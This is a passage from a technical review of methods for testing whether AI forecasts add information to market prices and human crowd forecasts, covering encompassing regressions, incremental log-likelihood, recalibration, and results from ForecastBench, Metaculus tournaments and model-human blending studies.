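This kind of regression comes from econometrics, where one forecast "encompasses" another if adding the second to the first brings no improvement. Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, proposed the test as a check on large models of the economy. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, regressed actual economic growth on two rival forecasts of it and left both weights free. In *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998) used a version with weights that add up to one.

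| Version | Weight on the first forecast | Weight on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Chong and Hendry | Fixed at 1 | Free |
| Fair and Shiller | Free | Free |
| Harvey and colleagues | 1 minus the second weight | Free |

Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, compared the three versions on simulated probability forecasts. The versions agreed when each forecaster made the best use of the information available. When forecasters used their information imperfectly and the second forecast added nothing, the version with weights that add up to one could detect added information too often in large samples, and the version with the first weight fixed at 1 could detect it too rarely. The version with free weights stayed accurate in large samples but gave somewhat too many false positives in small ones. Language models and traders probably don't use their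 information perfectly, so free weights are the safer choice.

The simulations combined probabilities directly, without converting them to log-odds. The later paper *Combining probability forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2011) shows that the choice between the two forms can change whether a forecast appears to add information. A researcher should pick one form in advance and report results from the other as a check.

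*At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) runs such a regression on the log-odds of rival recession forecasts, and one comparison gave a clear result. The favoured forecast had a coefficient of 0.630 and its rival had 0.003 (p = 0.958), so the rival added nothing detectable. The study uses a probit regression, in which a coefficient of roughly 0.6 corresponds to 1 in a logistic regression, so the favoured forecast was close to calibrated.

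Negative coefficients are harder to interpret, and Fair and Shiller explain how a sensible forecast can produce one. Suppose a model forecasts using Monday's news, and by Friday only a third of the crowd has reacted to what happened since. The crowd forecast has moved a third of the way to where it should be. The difference between the crowd's forecast and the model's is that move, and the best combination triples it, with a weight of 3 on the crowd and −2 on the model. The model's forecast is useful here only as a record of what people should have believed on Monday. A market price from Monday might work just as well, so a researcher who finds a negative coefficient should check whether it disappears when an earlier price is added to the regression.

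### Incremental log-likelihood

The coefficients become unreliable when the model's forecast is close to the crowd's. Fair and Shiller compared two commercial forecasters, DRI and WEFA, whose forecasts were so similar that neither had a significant coefficient when both were in the regression. Each was significant when paired with some of the simpler statistical models, so the result didn't mean that both were useless.

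Incremental log-likelihood avoids the problem by measuring how much the forecast improves as a whole. The researcher fits the regression with the crowd's log-odds alone, fits it again with both forecasts, and takes the difference in average log score. In the worked example, the crowd alone scores −0.611 and the two forecasts together score −0.587, so the model adds 0.024 nats per question. Over 100 such questions, the gain is 2.4 nats, which means the combined forecasts would assign the full set of actual outcomes about 11 times the probability that the crowd's forecasts would.

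This measure still works when a model nearly copies the crowd. Suppose a second model copies the crowd but moves a tenth of the way, in log-odds, towards the first model. It forecasts about 68% and 74%. The regression magnifies these small departures from the crowd, so the coefficient is 3.1, and both it and its standard error are ten times as large as before. But the combined forecasts are again 60% and 80%, and the incremental log-likelihood is still 0.024 nats, because the two models add the same information to the crowd's forecast.

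A model that stays this close to the crowd and reports whole percentages may lose much of its information to rounding. Incremental log-likelihood would correctly reflect that loss.

Vaticinus Research compared the two measures on 46 pairs of ForecastBench entries that differed only in whether the prompt contained the freeze value. Adding the freeze value lowered the coefficient by 0.19 in the median model family but barely changed incremental log-likelihood. The study attributes the fall in the coefficient to greater overlap between the model's forecast and the price. However, the variance inflation factor, a standard measure of that overlap, rose only from 1.3 to 1.6, which would widen the coefficient's standard error by about 11%. Overlap may therefore not explain the whole fall.

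Incremental log-likelihood does not depend on the sign of the coefficient on the model's forecast, so a model that is reliably wrong can appear to add as much information as one that is reliably right. It also does not penalize overconfidence, because the regression rescales the model's forecast. Researchers should therefore report the coefficient's sign and the model's own Brier score as well.

The measure is also too noisy to rank individual models. When Vaticinus Research split the questions in half at random, the models' rankings by Brier score were similar in both halves (correlation 0.87), but their rankings by incremental log-likelihood (0.09) and by the coefficient (0.22) were not. This may be partly because the models barely differed in how much they added. The study uses the measure only for large groups of forecasts.

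### Why subtracting the market's score doesn't change the ranking

A simpler way to compare each model with the market is to subtract the model's Brier score from the market price's. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this difference the Alpha Score, and it is zero for a model that copies the price.

If all the models answered the same questions, subtracting each model's Brier score from the market's ranks them exactly as the Brier score alone does, because the market's average score is the same for every model. Vaticinus Research checked this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and the two rankings were identical in every round.

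The worked example shows what such a ranking misses.

| Forecast | Brier score | Crowd's score minus its own | Combination value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend (60% and 80%) | 0.20 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| Copy of the crowd (always 70%) | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Model (45% and 95%) | 0.2225 | −0.0125 | 0.01 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0 |

The copy ranks above the model on both scores, even though only the model has anything to add to the crowd.

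When models answered different questions, subtracting the market's score can change their ranking, because it partly adjusts for how hard each model's questions were. That is a reasonable use for it, but Vaticinus Research shows that a full statistical adjustment for difficulty cancels out the market's score and gives the same ranking as adjusted Brier scores. In either case, the difference between the model's score and the market's measures replacement advantage.

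The sign of the difference still shows whether the model beat the price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov go further and treat a consistently positive Alpha Score as strong evidence of an informational edge. But by their own decomposition, the score may be positive only because the model is better calibrated.

### A crowd that any second forecast would improve

Poor calibration in the crowd can also distort combination value. Suppose an overconfident crowd gives 90% to half of the events and 10% to the other half, but these happen 80% and 20% of the time, respectively. If we combine its forecasts with those of a "model" that always answers 50%, the best weight on the model is 0.25 by the formula above, and the blend lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The constant 50% contains no information about any question and helps only because it pulls the crowd's forecasts towards the middle.

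Recalibrating the crowd forecast on earlier questions prevents this false gain. The encompassing regression does some of this recalibration, because a and b can shift and scale the crowd's log-odds without using the model's forecast. In the example, b would be 0.63, which would remove the overconfidence. The regression can't fully correct more complicated miscalibration, such as a bias that affects only very unlikely events.

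The same problem can produce a negative weight. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) combined bookmakers' closing odds on Italian football with a statistical model that rates each team's attack and defence from past goals. The weights had to add up to one, and when Pitcan allowed the model's weight to be negative, its best value was −0.225. The bookmakers' probabilities were slightly too moderate and the model's were even more moderate, so a negative weight on the model made the combined forecast more extreme. The negative weight therefore didn't mean that the model was reliably wrong. The adjustment did not reliably improve forecasts of later matches.

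Tiwari and colleagues recalibrate the crowd forecast by fitting a and b to questions that had resolved before the forecast date, without using any model forecasts. They leave the crowd forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved. After that, they fit a and b separately for each source and pull the estimates towards the overall fit. The source's own fit and the overall fit get equal weight once a source has 50 resolved questions.

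They also recalibrated the final blend with a more flexible method that can fit any increasing curve. This improved the blend's Brier score by 0.00066, about a quarter of the total gain of 0.0025. Because it could have given the blend an unfair advantage, they also applied the method to the crowd forecast. The crowd's score improved only from 0.07573 to 0.07556, which leaves a gain of about 0.0024. The comparison is convincing because both forecasts were recalibrated the same way.

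Recalibration can do harm when there are too few earlier questions. Vaticinus Research tried it on a single round of ForecastBench, and a group of models that had added almost nothing then appeared to add 0.05 nats. The estimated correction was so noisy that it made the price less accurate, and the models' forecasts, many of which resembled the original price, probably helped to undo the error. With only a few hundred questions, it is safer to use the original price in a regression with a and b free than to correct the price separately.

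### Optimism from fitting and scoring on the same questions

Adding a forecast to a regression never worsens the fit on the questions used for fitting, and by chance it nearly always improves the fit slightly. Even if the model's forecast adds no information beyond the crowd's, the expected incremental log-likelihood is about 1/(2N) nats per question on N independent questions, because of the standard result that twice the total gain in log-likelihood averages 1 when the added variable is irrelevant. That is 0.01 nats per question with 50 questions and 0.002 with 250.

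The usual correction is to subtract 1/(2N). If four models are added at once, the correction is 4/(2N), because each extra coefficient adds its own false gain. The corrected figure will often be negative for a worthless model. It should stay negative, because rounding such figures up to zero before averaging them would bring the bias back.

The correction matters most when the number of questions changes over time. ForecastBench's earlier rounds had about 250 resolved market questions each, but the 2026 rounds in the Vaticinus Research study had about 40 to 100. Without a correction, the newest models would have seemed to add more just because fewer of their questions had resolved. Across the study, the correction removed about three-quarters of the models' apparent contribution.

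Another approach is to fit the regression on half of the questions, score it on the other half, and swap the halves. This removes the optimism but makes the score too low, because each fit uses only half the data. A model that adds nothing to the crowd's forecast would score about −1/N on average, or −0.004 nats with 250 questions. A score slightly below zero is therefore no evidence that the model's forecast would make the crowd's worse.

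### Related questions and repeated tests

All these calculations assume that questions are independent. A question set might ask whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates by each of ten dates, and one surprising announcement could settle most of them. Counting them as ten separate successes for the model would make the result look far more certain than it is.

Related questions also increase the false gain from fitting. If 250 questions form 50 groups of five, and the questions in each group have the same forecasts and always resolve the same way, they contain only as much evidence as 50 questions. The expected false gain is then 0.01 nats, and subtracting 0.002 removes only a fifth of it.

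Tiwari and colleagues grouped their 4,974 questions by shared event or series, which gave 4,119 groups. To calculate the confidence interval, they resampled whole groups at random and measured how much the average gain varied. Pooling forecasts from many models requires similar care. Vaticinus Research analysed 370,972 forecasts, but many models answered each question, so there were at most a few thousand separate outcomes.

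Repeated forecasts of the same series overlap in time, which creates further correlation. For example, a single shock affects several monthly inflation forecasts made six months ahead. Econometricians have a standard adjustment for this, but Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that it often fails. For forecasts made six periods ahead, it gave an impossible negative variance in about 20% of simulations with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight.

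Testing many models creates another kind of false gain. If 20 models add nothing and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass at the 5% level. On 250 questions, the best of the 20 would typically show a gain of about 0.009 nats, and the standard correction would remove only 0.002 of that. Different prompts, question categories and recalibration methods also count as extra tests if the researcher tries them and keeps the best.

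Researchers can require stronger evidence from each model as the number of models grows, or limit the expected share of false positives among the models that pass. It is often better to choose one model, or one average of several models, using earlier questions and test only that choice on later ones.

### A recommended procedure

The most convincing evidence comes from questions not used for fitting or selection, so the following procedure reserves the later questions for testing.

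1. Before looking at the outcomes, choose the crowd forecast, the models, the main measure and the smallest gain that would matter in practice. Tiwari and colleagues set theirs at 0.001 on the Brier score.
2. Sort the questions by forecast date and choose a cutoff. Fit only on questions that had resolved by the cutoff, and test only on forecasts made after it. Keep all questions about the same event on one side. Tiwari and colleagues also left a gap of eight weeks between the two periods.
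3. Recalibrate the crowd forecast on the earlier questions, if there are enough of them, and then leave the correction alone.
4. Fit the encompassing regression on the earlier questions and fix its coefficients. If there are several candidate models, choose among them at this stage.
5. On the later questions, compare the combined forecast with the recalibrated crowd forecast using both the Brier and log scores. Resample whole events to calculate the confidence interval.
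6. On the same later questions, calculate the average of (y − g)(f − g), with the recalibrated crowd forecast as g, and test whether it is above zero. This is the test that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed after finding that the ordinary regression test was unreliable when errors aren't normally distributed, as errors on yes-or-no questions never are.
7. Repeat the analysis with the model's forecasts shuffled among questions that have similar crowd forecasts. Any gain that remains comes from the method.
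8. Report every model tested, including those that added nothing.

Step 5 measures the improvement a user would have had, and step 6 tests whether the model's disagreements with the crowd point in the right direction at all. Step 6 needs much less data. In the worked example, about 160 independent questions would give it an 80% chance of detecting the model's information, while showing that the blend has a better Brier score would take about 630. Step 5 needs more because the Brier score penalizes the blend for moving away from the crowd. This penalty cancels half of the benefit but none of the noise, and halving the benefit quadruples the number of questions needed.

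Detecting gains of a realistic size takes even more forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to detect that an agent's Brier score beats the market's by 0.02, and roughly four times as many if the difference is 0.01. Tiwari and colleagues' later test set had 947 independent groups of questions, but detecting a gain of the size they saw would have taken about 1,800, so their inconclusive result on that set is weak evidence either way. With only 76 questions, Alur and colleagues could only narrow the best weight on their system to between 0.42 and 1.

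A null result is more informative if the same method can detect added information elsewhere, as it did in Pitcan's football study. Pitcan chose how much weight to give the statistical model when combining it with the bookmakers' odds, using six seasons of matches, and tested that weight on the next seven, this time without allowing negative weights. In both periods, the best weight was zero and forecasts got steadily worse as the weight increased. Goals may be too rare to measure a team's strength well, so Pitcan built a second version of the model from shots on target. This version got a weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals version, so the method could detect new information. The shots version still got a weight of zero when combined with the bookmakers' odds.

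## Benchmark results: accuracy and information beyond the market price

Researchers have measured the accuracy of AI forecasts far more often than the information those forecasts add to a market price. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters, but the few tests of added information had mostly found very little of it.

### Parity with the best human forecasters

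In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from several developers had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. In the institute's tests of whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters', the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these differences is statistically significant, but this does not show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

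Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in early results. Looking up figures and calculating base rates helps on dataset questions. These questions have no market price, so success on them can't show that a system adds information beyond the market's forecast.

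Good Judgment objects that the comparison uses superforecasts from July 2024. The 2026 systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty, which is a good reason to distrust small differences. Good Judgment also objects that some "market questions" are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

The published scores are also hard to compare across dates. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. ForecastBench rescales scores using the average difficulty of all its market questions, and that average had risen. Only scores from the same day are comparable. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 to the superforecasters' 75.6.

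Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem of an old baseline, because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, so −1 means that the bots did worse by 0.01 nats. Wilson gives these averages for the bot team:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
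|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots' improvement since 2025 is too large to be luck. The latest gap between the two teams is only 0.26 points, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% confidence interval of about six points in each direction, so either team could be several points better. The professionals also did better individually, with four of the ten scoring higher than every bot.

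The choice of bots also affects the score. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring tournament, in which Metaculus picked the ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Neither lucky selection nor copying the professionals can therefore explain the close result.

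Bots have also done well in open competition. In August 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, whose system came third in the spring Cup. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a large part. Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised forecasting systems now equal or beat top humans and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

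### Why parity leaves added information undecided

Two forecasters can be equally accurate because they submit nearly the same numbers, or because they make different mistakes of similar size. A user who already has one forecast gains almost nothing from the other if the numbers are nearly the same, but gains a good deal if the mistakes are different.

The gain is easy to calculate when two forecasts f and g have the same Brier score B. Their simple average scores

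B − E[(f − g)²] / 4

so it beats both unless they are identical. If the forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, the average improves the Brier score by 0.0025, which happens to be the size of the gain that Tiwari and colleagues measured. If they typically differ by one point, the improvement is 0.000025. To know what an equally accurate model adds, we need to know how far its forecasts are from the crowd's, and a leaderboard doesn't show that.

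In a test summarised by Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions by an AI system, the market and superforecasters from November 2024 onwards. The AI was about as accurate as the market, but according to its explanation for the April 2026 forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system that stays close to the market because it relies on market data can match the market's accuracy while adding almost no information.

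ForecastBench's parity result is also limited because it compares AI systems with superforecasters, not with the market price. The 2026 systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their forecasts can't be averaged and the formula can't be applied. Comparing each system with the market price is more direct.

### How 527 entrants compared with the price

In August 2026, Dominus compared the accuracy of ForecastBench entrants with that of the market price, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions from 33 rounds. For each of the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved questions, Dominus subtracted the market price's Brier score from the entrant's. Dominus then resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate how much each difference could vary by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entrants were significantly less accurate than the price and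 none was significantly more accurate.

ForecastBench scores entrants against the due-date price, which is more accurate than the freeze value they received. The test was therefore harder than the post suggests when it describes the benchmark price as the one entrants "were handed". In a simpler count without significance tests, 69 of 273 leaderboard entries scored above the level that Dominus calculates for submitting the freeze value unchanged, and only 34 scored above the level for the due-date price.

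Two entrants scored better than the due-date price, but neither lead was statistically significant after correction for 527 tests. Cassi's May 2026 system was ahead by 0.0220 (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). A single winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to remain significant after the correction. Dominus argues that these two deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

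That argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus probably tested it on many of the same questions a few weeks later. The p-value of 0.004 therefore makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Still, copying can't explain the lead by itself, because a system that submitted the live price on the due date would score exactly level with the benchmark's price.

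Most of the other entrants did much worse. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the freeze value. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50, their median score was 51.5 without the freeze value and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculates that submitting the freeze value unchanged would score 70.93, so on average the models' adjustments made their forecasts less accurate than the price.

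A mirrored copy of Dominus's forum post has a placeholder instead of a link to the code, but the forecasts and the scoring code are public, and the post explains its method in enough detail for someone to rebuild the analysis. The formula in the post reproduces the superforecasters' published score of 75.6, which is easy to check by hand.

Even if every figure is right, the result concerns replacement advantage. An entrant that loses to the price may still improve it in combination.

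### What two years of models added to the price

A June 2026 study by Vaticinus Research tested directly whether AI forecasts add information beyond the market price. It covers 370,972 forecasts on resolved market questions from 25 rounds of ForecastBench between July 2024 and May 2026. The models range from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 to versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and most appear with several different prompts, for a total of 342 configurations. For each configuration in each round, the researchers calculated the incremental log-likelihood beyond the price and subtracted the gain expected from chance.

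The average gain was 0.0012 nats per forecast. Over 100 questions, that would raise the probability assigned to the full set of outcomes by only about 13%. For calibrated forecasts, a 0.01 improvement in the Brier score from new information corresponds to at least 0.02 nats. By that conversion, 0.0012 nats corresponds to a Brier score improvement of at most 0.0006, which is a quarter of the gain in the study by Tiwari and colleagues.

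Newer models showed no sign of adding more information beyond the market price than older ones. The round averages fell by 0.0040 nats a year (95% confidence interval 0.0017 to 0.0078). When the researchers gave more weight to rounds with more questions, the decline was 0.0020 nats a year and no longer clearly different from zero. Models released by mid-2024 averaged +0.0014 nats, and those from 2026 averaged −0.0024. Useful information can't be negative, so the decline probably comes from noise or an imperfect correction in the smaller recent rounds.

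The researchers also checked one round by fitting the regression on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, which gave −0.001 nats. This confirms, as they say, that the models added almost nothing. But a model that added nothing would average about −0.004 nats on this check, so the models may have made a real contribution of around 0.003 nats.

The 46 matched pairs of prompts, with and without the freeze value, help explain why better accuracy doesn't imply more added information. With the freeze value, forecasts moved towards the price in all 17 model families, by a median of 7.7 percentage points, and the Brier score improved by a median of 0.033. Incremental log-likelihood went from 0.0008 to 0.0028 nats, both close to zero, so the more accurate forecasts were still of little use to someone who already had the price.

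Tiwari and colleagues found that showing models the outside forecast roughly halved their combination value, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 on the Brier score. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Vaticinus result, because the models there added so little to begin with that a loss of half would be hard to detect.

A near-zero result would mean little if nobody could add information to these prices, so Vaticinus Research applied the same measure to 23 superforecasters from the July 2024 round, who had answered 56 market questions between them. Individually, they added an average of 0.091 nats, about 75 times the models' figure, and their median forecast added 0.117 nats. On the same 56 questions, the models averaged −0.003 nats.

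### How well the comparison holds up

Vaticinus Research builds forecasting systems, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models alone aren't enough. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the paper's interpretation more than its arithmetic, because the underlying data are public and the paper says its scripts are too. Dominus's matched comparison also supports the conclusion, since the models' input made the market price a less accurate forecast.

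The paper is too generous in calling its reference a "liquid market price", because only one of the four sources, Polymarket, is a real-money market. Karger and colleagues select questions with a lot of activity, but they also aim to draw equally from each source, so real-money prices are a minority. If the other crowd forecasts are easier to improve on, the models' failure to add information to them is more striking and the superforecasters' success is less impressive.

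Forecasts can add little to the market price on many of the questions. In Dominus's data, half of the prices were within five points of 0% or 100%. The average entrant did best relative to the price when the price was closest to 50%. A low average contribution could therefore hide a larger one on the more uncertain questions, but the Vaticinus study doesn't report results by price.

The lack of search matters more. Some prompts included news articles, but most of the models had to answer from their training data and the question itself. A model whose training data is months old has little chance of correcting a price that traders update every day, however well it reasons. The flat trend shows that two years of better models didn't make up for missing news, but it doesn't measure how much the same models would add if they could do research.

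The superforecasters did have access to news, including up to ten days of it from after Karger and colleagues recorded the freeze value. Vaticinus Research describes the forecasts as made "at the freeze" and apparently uses the freeze value as its price, so the human figure partly reflects the superforecasters' newer information.

The superforecaster median was more accurate than the market price in both analyses, by roughly 0.02 to 0.04 in Brier score, where lower is better. Vaticinus Research reports scores of 0.131 for the price and 0.087 for the median on its 56 questions. Dominus, using the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round, finds 0.1003 for the price and 0.0830 for the median.

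| | Price's Brier score | Superforecaster median | Superforecasters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaticinus Research, apparently the freeze value | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| Dominus, due-date price | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.017 |

The superforecasters' lead shrinks by about 60% with the newer price. The samples differ by only one question, which can't account for a change this large. On these questions, the market improved by about 0.03 in ten days, four times the average across ForecastBench. By the conversion above, that improvement corresponds to at least 0.06 nats, or about two-thirds of the information the average superforecaster seemed to add.

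This calculation is rough, because it assumes calibrated prices and rests on fewer than 60 outcomes. The superforecasters also answered at different times during the ten days, so they didn't have all the news reflected in the later price. But the calculation is enough to show that the ratio of 75 to 1 shouldn't be read as a difference in forecasting ability. Most of the models had no access to the news that moved the market, and comparing both groups on the same questions doesn't correct for that.

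The human figure is imprecise for other reasons too. The 23 superforecasters answered about 28 questions each, too few for the half-and-half check. When the researchers resampled questions, the gap between superforecasters and models was 0.087 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177. If a few questions had resolved differently, the gap could have been much smaller.

Superforecasters probably add information beyond market prices, since their median still beat the due-date price. More recently, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared its forecasts with Polymarket's prices for 16 races, both taken the day before the election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican wins, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

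This is weaker evidence than 16 independent races would provide. In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. One correct judgment about the national mood could explain all three. Iowa alone accounts for about two-fifths of the superforecasters' lead, and Good Judgment chose to publish the comparison after they had won.

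### Which systems the result covers

The evidence that AI forecasts add little to the crowd's is strongest for a single language model prompted without doing its own research. On ForecastBench, such models added almost nothing to the crowd forecasts, and newer ones did no better. Old prices and unequal access to news don't undermine this conclusion, because an out-of-date price should be easier to improve on, and the models still improved on it little.

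Models may still add a little information beyond the market price. Vaticinus Research tested one configuration at a time, and an average of several models could add more because some of their errors cancel. This may partly explain why Tiwari and colleagues found a small gain from four models that also had no search. They also found that the models moved the forecast less in markets with more participants, which suggests that models have the least to add in the busiest markets.

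The evidence is still inconclusive for systems that search and combine many forecasts. Vaticinus Research looked at systems that outside teams entered in 13 of the rounds. These systems averaged 0.0040 nats, compared with 0.0012 for the benchmark's own models (p = 0.04). But their average fell to about zero without the best round, and the researchers treat the finding only as a hypothesis.

Even 0.0040 nats would be a poor result for a system with live search. The due-date price is better than the freeze value by 0.0076 on average, which corresponds to at least 0.015 nats. A system that only looked up the due-date price would have added almost four times as much to the freeze value as these entrants did. Their small positive average can't show that research finds information traders lack.

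Cassi's lead over the due-date price is better evidence, because fresher news from before the due date can't easily explain it. But Cassi is only one system, which the Forecasting Research Institute noticed because it ranked high, and part of its lead could come from correcting the price's calibration. The next step is to run the encompassing regression on Cassi's later forecasts, with the due-date price as the crowd forecast. ForecastBench already records both the forecasts and the prices.

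## Combining model and human forecasts

The near-zero result on ForecastBench mostly concerns single models that couldn't search the news. Other studies have combined model and human forecasts directly, and several report a gain. The size of the gain depends on the crowd, the model, and how the researcher sets the weights.

### How to set the weights

If a blend gives weight λ to the model's forecast f and 1 − λ to the crowd's forecast g, its Brier score is

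λ × (model's score) + (1 − λ) × (crowd's score) − λ(1 − λ) × E[(f − g)²]

where E again means the average over questions. Without the last term, blending in a less accurate model would always make the crowd's forecast worse. The last term rewards disagreement. A less accurate model therefore deserves a positive weight only if its Brier score exceeds the crowd's by less than the mean squared difference between the two forecasts.

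The simple average sets λ to one half, so it needs no past questions and can't overfit, but it may give a poor model too much weight. Weighting the model improves on the crowd as long as the weight is less than twice the best one, so the simple average helps only if the best weight is above a quarter. On ForecastGym, the simple average was less accurate than the market price alone (0.189 against 0.176).

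A smaller fixed weight is safer. Using half of the best weight, such as 15% when the best is 30%, still achieves three-quarters of the available gain. The researcher can choose the weight from experience or from a modest set of past questions. Trying many weights on the test questions and reporting the best one would be overfitting.

With enough resolved questions, a regression can estimate the weights, which are usually required to sum to one. In a small sample, fitting even a single weight can reduce accuracy. Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with the market price on 76 ForecastBench market questions, fitting the weight for each question on the other questions. The combination scored 0.079, worse than the system's own 0.075. The risk is greater with several similar models, because a regression can barely separate their contributions and may give one a large positive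 weight and another a large negative one. Researchers can limit this by penalizing large weights or ruling out negative ones.

Weights can also differ by source, so that a model's forecast gets more weight when combined with a small forecasting platform's than with a busy market's. Setting these weights requires resolved questions from each source, and the weights are erratic when there are few. Tiwari and colleagues therefore pull each source's weights towards a common set. As in their recalibration, the source's own weights and the common set count equally when the source has 50 resolved questions.

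They compared several methods on their 4,974 questions:

| Method | Brier score | Gain over the recalibrated outside forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated outside forecast alone | 0.0757 | – |
| One set of weights for all sources | 0.0743 | 1.9% |
| Weights by source, none negative | 0.0739 | 2.5% |
| Weights by source, negative allowed | 0.0732 | 3.35% |
| Decision trees | 0.0730 | 3.6% |

Letting the weights differ by source improved the Brier score by 0.0011 (95% confidence interval 0.0003 to 0.0019). The decision trees could also use the time left and how far the models disagreed, but they weren't significantly better than weights by source. A researcher with a few thousand questions probably has little to gain from anything more complicated than weights by source.

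Learned settings may also work poorly on a different kind of question. Alur and colleagues found this when they corrected their system's tendency to forecast too close to 50%. Multiplying the log-odds by a constant from an earlier theoretical paper lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A multiplier learned from another set of questions lowered it only to 0.1104. A flexible curve learned from that same set gave 0.1134, hardly better than no correction.

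In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the models' stated confidence was no better than chance at picking out the questions on which they would beat the outside forecast. The models' past record was a better guide, so the weight given to a model's forecast should depend on its record rather than its stated confidence.

### What a combination should have to beat

The first comparison should be between the blend and the recalibrated crowd, because a blend can score better just by correcting the crowd's calibration. A stricter test compares the gain from adding the model with the gain from adding another person, since extra people also improve a crowd's forecast. A model that helps less than one more person may not be worth adding unless it is much cheaper.

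Adding another person helps a small crowd much more than a large one. Suppose individual forecasts vary around the average of a very large crowd with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average of n people then has an expected Brier score that is 0.0225/n worse than the large crowd's. Adding a third person to two improves the score by about 0.0038, but adding a ninth to eight improves it by only 0.0003. A model that improves the average of eight people by 0.0025 therefore helps far more than a ninth person would. If it improved the average of two people by the same amount, adding a third person would help more.

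None of the combination studies below makes this comparison, although ForecastBench's 2024 survey includes the individual forecasts needed for it. A researcher could leave out one superforecaster at a time, then add either that person's forecasts or a model's to the rest.

Adding a person's forecast to a market price is harder, because anyone who trades changes the price. The best substitute is a second human source, such as another market or a superforecaster median from the same moment.

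### Letting the model do the combining

In an early study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 combine the human forecasts with their own. The models first forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The researchers then told them the median human forecast and asked them to revise their answers if necessary.

| | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of model and human median |
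|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The revisions made the forecasts 17% to 28% more accurate, but for both models an equal-weight average of the model and human forecasts was significantly more accurate still. The models' forecasts had moved roughly in proportion to their distance from the human median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87, so the revisions were in effect weighted averages too.

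This doesn't show that either model added anything to the human forecast, because Schoenegger and colleagues compared the average with the revised forecasts, not with the human median alone. By the blending formula, the average would beat the human median only if GPT-4's forecasts typically differed from the median by more than about 28 percentage points, and Claude 2's by more than about 40. Gaps that large are possible if the models stayed near 50% while people were confident, but that is a strong assumption.

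Newer models haven't clearly overcome the problem. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied "mention markets" on the prediction market Kalshi, where people bet on whether a company will use a certain word in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 scored 0.199 (lower is better) with news and the previous call's transcript, and 0.167 when the prompt also included the market price. When the prompt told the model to treat the price as a starting point and update it, the score improved to 0.147. The price alone scored 0.140, which is better than all three of the model's scores.

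Alur and colleagues saw something similar when a language model combined ten forecasts from their own agents. The model gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean's 0.1140. It did better than the mean, with a score of 0.1125, only when it could run new searches to settle the agents' disagreements and the system ignored its revisions unless the model was highly confident.

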